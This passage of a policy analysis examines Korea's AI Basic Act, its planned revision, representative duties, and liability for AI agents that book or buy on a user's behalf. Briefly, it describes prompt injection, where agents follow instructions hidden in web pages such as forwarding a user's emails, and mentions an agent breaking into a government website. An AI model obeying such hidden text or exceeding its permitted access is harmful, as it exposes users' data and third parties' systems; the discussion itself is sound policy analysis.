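The National Information Society Agency, a public body that supports the government's digital policy, has commissioned a study to define more precisely who must appoint a representative, what the representative does and how the procedure works. The researchers are also to suggest changes to the decree and notices. They will compare Korea's laws on privacy, online services and e-commerce with the rules in the EU, the United States and China.

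The study supports the companies' complaint that the details are unclear, but it doesn't excuse them from filing. OpenAI and Google are so far above the thresholds that no plausible clarification would exempt them. A company with $7 million in AI revenue and hardly any Korean customers has a much better reason to wait for the results.

The EU bases the duty to appoint a representative mainly on the kind of AI, not the company's size. As 이 notes, its AI Act requires one from foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A small foreign vendor of hiring software needs a representative in the EU but may not need one in Korea, while the Finnish cartoon app needs one in Korea but may not in the EU. The European approach seems better suited to the three tasks in Article 36, which all concern high-impact or high-performance AI.

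Size thresholds can exempt companies that violate the rules, as the game scheme shows. Over three years, the game regulator asked 277 foreign companies to correct violations, but only 40 (14 percent) were on the list of companies that must have a representative. The scheme counts daily installations of each game separately, so a company with many small games can stay below the threshold. One French company received 22 correction requests about 19 games. Kim Jae-won, a member of the National Assembly, told the regulator in October that companies with repeated violations should have to appoint a representative even if they are small (곽).

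The AI Basic Act's fourth test works similarly, but only after a company has ignored an order and the ministry has fined it. The study could examine an earlier trigger, such as two orders within a year, or a return to the draft's version, in which a request for data after an incident was enough. It could also determine whether a company with several AI apps must count their users together.

Foreign companies may soon need a domestic representative under another law, which the broadcasting and communications regulator is preparing to protect users of AI services. The outline that researchers presented on 30 November 2026 includes a separate requirement to appoint one, according to 서 (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽*. The provider of a single chatbot could then need a representative under three laws, each with different tasks and a different registration process. It could probably appoint the same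 subsidiary for all three, and a single government register would save it from filing the same address several times.

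## September to December 2026: drafting the first major revision

The ministry began preparing to revise the AI Basic Act about two months after it took effect. In late March 2026 it set up a study group of about 50 people with three divisions, one for academics and legal experts, one for industry and one for civil society. The divisions discuss the Act's problems separately, then try to reconcile their views in a full meeting.

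In September a smaller drafting group started to turn these discussions into articles of law. It consists of the division leaders and experts who check the text article by article. According to ZDNet Korea, the leaders take part because written minutes did not fully convey what members had meant. The National Information Society Agency, which also commissioned the study of domestic representatives, runs the group.

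An official at the agency said that where the divisions disagree sharply, the group may write two or more versions of an article. On loan screening, for instance, one version could exempt AI that a company uses only internally, and another could cover any company whose AI seriously affects outsiders. Writing alternative versions would keep the majority from leaving out objections, but the ministry would have to make the hardest choices.

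The ministry planned to consult other authorities and pursue the changes in the fourth quarter. It does not appear to have published a draft by early December. According to a ZDNet Korea headline, the government said on 16 November that it would improve the Act to support innovation by companies. This suggests relief for companies more than new rights for affected persons.

Even a draft published in December would take months to become law. A government bill normally needs 40 days of public notice, a regulatory review and Cabinet approval before it reaches the Assembly, although a ministry can save time by having an Assembly member introduce the bill. The last major amendments were promulgated three weeks after the Assembly passed them, and the parts that needed a decree took effect six months after that. On that schedule, a revision passed at the end of February 2027 would take full effect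 in late September. Narrow changes can go ahead separately, as the measure on publicly funded training data did when the Cabinet approved it on 13 October (ZDNet Korea).

### The legislative framework of 6 November

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee approved a framework for all ministries to follow when they propose laws on AI. Members of the current Assembly introduced 477 bills that mention AI between its opening in 2024 and 19 October 2026, about 29 months. The previous Assembly produced 170 in four years, so the monthly rate has risen from about 3.5 to more than 16. *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026) reports a growing need to keep the bills consistent with each other. Many of the 477 probably mention AI but have little to do with regulating it. 안 counts only nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act itself between 22 June and 3 August.

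김 describes four principles:

- If the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or its lower-level rules before proposing a new one.
- Rules for companies should clarify existing standards before they add duties.
- Defence and national security, which the Act excludes, should have separate legislation.
- If misuse of AI actually endangers life, safety or basic rights and existing laws cannot cope, the government should legislate quickly.

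The committee also kept open the option of separate laws in areas where speed matters to industry, such as AI data centres. Its vice-chairman, Ha Jung-woo, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public (조).

For a foreign provider, the first principle should mean fewer statutes to follow. But the committee can only monitor ministries, and Assembly members can still introduce any bill they like. The communications regulator is also still pursuing its own law to protect users of AI services, and could argue that existing laws leave them unprotected. If it succeeds, providers will have to deal with a second AI statute and a second regulator.

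The legislation on defence and security still has no date. It could give foreign developers duties, such as testing or keeping weapons under human control, for the military AI that the Act excludes.

### Agents that act for a user

The drafting group is also looking at AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by operating other software, and at "physical AI", such as robots. The Act's largest gap is in its coverage of agents. Its duties mostly concern the information AI gives people or how it is used to evaluate them, but an agent can also spend their money or delete their files.

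Suppose a woman in Daegu asks a Korean travel app to book a flight to Osaka on "4/5", meaning 5 April. The app's agent, which runs on an American developer's model, reads the date as 4 May and uses her saved card to buy a non-refundable ticket for 400,000 won.

The app must tell the user that it uses generative AI. Flight booking falls outside the fields listed in Article 2(4), so the agent is almost certainly not high-impact, and the duties on human oversight and records in Article 34 don't apply. Article 32 may cover the American model, but it doesn't determine who pays for the ticket.

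The Act also does little for the people an agent contacts. Its notices are for users, and a hotel clerk who answers a call from an agent with a lifelike voice is not a user of the app. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has to tell the clerk that the caller is a machine.

### Who is liable?

Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said at the seminar on 16 November that agents can take many steps in a short time, which makes it hard to find out afterwards where a mistake happened. Jeong also thinks the Act includes too little on how developers and service operators should share responsibility (ZDNet Korea).

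In the flight example, the model may have misread the date, or the app may have passed it on in the wrong format. The woman might also have approved a screen that clearly showed 4 May. Jeong's question about updates adds another possibility, that the model read Korean dates correctly until the developer changed it. In that case the app company did nothing wrong in choosing the model, but it may have been careless if it never tested the new version.

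The woman could sue under general Korean law. For a negligence claim, she would have to show that a company was at fault, which she could hardly do without its records. The Product Liability Act does not require proof of fault, but it covers only movable goods, which probably excludes online services. The law is clearer for physical AI such as delivery robots, which are plainly products. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly include software.

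The usual "as is" terms of consumer AI services offer her little help either. Korean law voids standard terms that exclude liability for intent or gross negligence, but that rule does not cover an ordinary misreading of a date.

### Records and compensation

For the flight, the accident records that Jeong wants companies to keep would have to include the woman's request, the date the app sent to the model, the model's version and answer, and whatever she approved before the payment. The app company has some of this information and the American developer has the rest, so a duty on only one of them would produce incomplete records.

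Detailed records reduce privacy. An agent that sorts someone's email handles messages from people who never agreed to use it, and a complete log would contain copies of what they wrote. The revision could limit this loss of privacy by requiring companies to record the agent's actions but not the full content it reads, and to delete the logs after a fixed period.

Jeong also finds that the Act does not deal adequately with compensation, and calls for discussion of how to connect it with existing liability rules and insurance. Korea already has a model in its rules for self-driving cars. Each car must have a device that records whether the driver or the system was in control. After an accident, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

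A similar scheme for agents would help most with small losses, because nobody will sue an American company over a 400,000 won ticket. The travel app's insurer could refund the woman within weeks and argue with the developer later. The developer would then face claims from insurers, which have lawyers and staff who can read logs, instead of scattered complaints from consumers. Insurers would need data on how often agents make mistakes, and they may charge high premiums until they have it.

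### When a human must approve

Jeong wants to separate tasks that need a person's approval beforehand from those an agent can handle alone, because checking the work only after the agent has finished may be too late to prevent damage. Requiring approval for every step would leave little point in using an agent.

The easiest distinction to make is between actions the user can and can't undo. The travel agent could search and compare flights freely but would have to show the date, price and refund conditions before paying. Some foreign products already work roughly like this. OpenAI designed the ChatGPT agent it launched in July 2025 to ask users before taking consequential actions such as purchases.

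Such a rule would still need exceptions. People who have to approve every carton of milk will soon stop reading the screen, and they will miss mistakes such as an order for 40 cartons. A spending limit would avoid some of this, but a single limit for all services would be too high for groceries and too low for flights. It seems better for the law to require approval for serious or irreversible actions and leave the amounts to guidelines.

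Kang Ji-won, the lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told the same seminar that some companies are considering a "medium-risk" group, which the Act doesn't require, for services that are not high-impact but could still harm consumers. Most AI agents for shopping and travel would fit. Kang also advised companies to check risks from the planning stage, not only in a legal review just before launch.

### Kim Hyun's bill

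Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven other members introduced a bill on AI agents on 25 June 2026. It would require operators to define an agent's permissions in advance and to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when the agent connects to outside systems (안).

The second duty addresses a well-known weakness of AI agents, which sometimes follow instructions hidden in the web pages they read, such as an instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. An operator can reduce the danger by not letting the same agent both read unknown websites and send private files without approval.

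A foreign developer that offers its agent directly to Koreans would have to decide what the agent may do by default and show that it had considered these attacks. Large developers already do much of this. The duty is harder to assign when a Korean company builds the agent on a foreign developer's model, since the company chooses which accounts and systems to connect and the developer may know nothing about them. The bill would work best if it made the Korean company responsible for permissions and the developer responsible for how well the model resists hidden instructions.

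Permissions would not have helped the woman in Daegu, because the agent bought a ticket, which she had allowed it to do. The bill is mainly about preventing accidents, so the Assembly would still need to decide who pays when they happen.

Kim's bill also fits awkwardly with the framework of the committee, which prefers clarifying duties to adding them. The bill's supporters could cite the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website as evidence that the danger is real. Jeong, who is more cautious about new rules, would want an assessment of the bill's effects first.

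### Licences and number plates

Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, made a more radical proposal at a government strategy meeting on 25 November that the science minister attended. Yoon suggested graded licences for people who research and develop AI, and identifiers for autonomous AI, similar to car number plates. Yoon argues that pre-release checks cannot control the risks of what a product later does by itself, and make it hard to establish responsibility after an accident (Electronic Times).

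Identifiers seem useful and fairly cheap. A hotel or a bank could see which company's agent was contacting it and whom to call if something went wrong. They would work much better if other countries accepted the same format, since most agents that Koreans use are foreign. Licences would be a far bigger change, because the Act has no approval step for AI. Korea probably could not require a licence from an engineer in San Francisco, except by refusing the finished product. The ministry has not adopted either idea.

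### What would change for a foreign developer

Most of the other proposals would change existing duties. The table shows how each would affect a foreign developer if it became law.

| Proposal | Likely effect on a foreign developer |
|---|---|
| Kim Hyun's bill on agents | Set permissions in advance and manage the risks of outside connections |
| Jeong's suggestions on liability | Keep records of agents' actions; possibly reimburse Korean insurers or customers |
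| Ahn Cheol-soo's and Kim Woo-young's labelling bills | Add machine-readable marks under Ahn's; skip labels on simple edits under Kim's |
| Industry federation's proposals | Give Korean deployers more documents, but leave them responsible for their own high-impact uses |
| Jeon Jong-deok's bill on managing staff | Treat more personnel software as high-impact |
| Kim Sung-won's bill on high-risk models | Face possible designation even below 10^26 operations |
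| Cho In-cheol's bill on representatives | Appoint its Korean subsidiary, if it has one |
| Lee Hun-gi's bill on training data | Have a clearer right to train on data that is not personal |

Lee Hun-gi of the Democratic Party and other members introduced the training data bill on 26 June. It would amend the Act to say that developers can use non-personal data to develop and train AI. This would be of limited help, because a novel or a newspaper article is usually not personal data but still has a copyright owner. Unless the Assembly also changes copyright law, a foreign developer would be unwise to treat the provision as permission to copy Korean books.

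The federation's request for clearer roles has the best chance of being adopted, since it fits the committee's second principle and American developers want much the same thing. Proposals that add duties will probably be harder to pass unless a serious accident increases support for them.

### The end of the minimum grace period

The ministry's promise of at least one year without fines runs out on 22 January 2027. By early December, the ministry did not appear to have said whether it would extend the grace period. It can do so without changing the law and could wait until the last moment, as it did with the decree.

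If the ministry lets the period expire, it can go back to ordinary investigations and fines, including direct fines for failing to give advance notice or appoint a representative.

Even a direct fine takes some time, because Korea's general law on administrative fines requires the ministry to tell the company what it intends to do and give it at least ten days to respond. If the company objects within 60 days of receiving the fine, the fine loses its effect and a court decides the matter.

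The same law lets authorities impose fines for up to five years after a violation ends, so in theory the ministry could punish conduct from 2026. Doing so would break its promise, and a court might well overturn the fine. A company that still has no notice on its chatbot in late January has no such protection, because its violation is ongoing.

The best argument for an extension is that the ministry is still revising its guidelines on which AI systems count as high-impact and what their operators must do. It aims to finish in January but may take until the middle of 2027, according to the daily Seoul Shinmun. If it takes that long, the ministry would find it hard to defend fining a foreign vendor of hiring software in February under criteria it planned to replace in June.

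The argument is much weaker for advance notices and representatives. Companies have had since January 2026 to add a sentence to their terms of use or send the ministry a name and address, and none of the bills would abolish either duty. The ministry could vary the grace period by duty, rather than by industry and company size as it suggested in 2025. It could start by fining companies that haven't given notice or named a representative, while it finishes the rules on high-impact AI.
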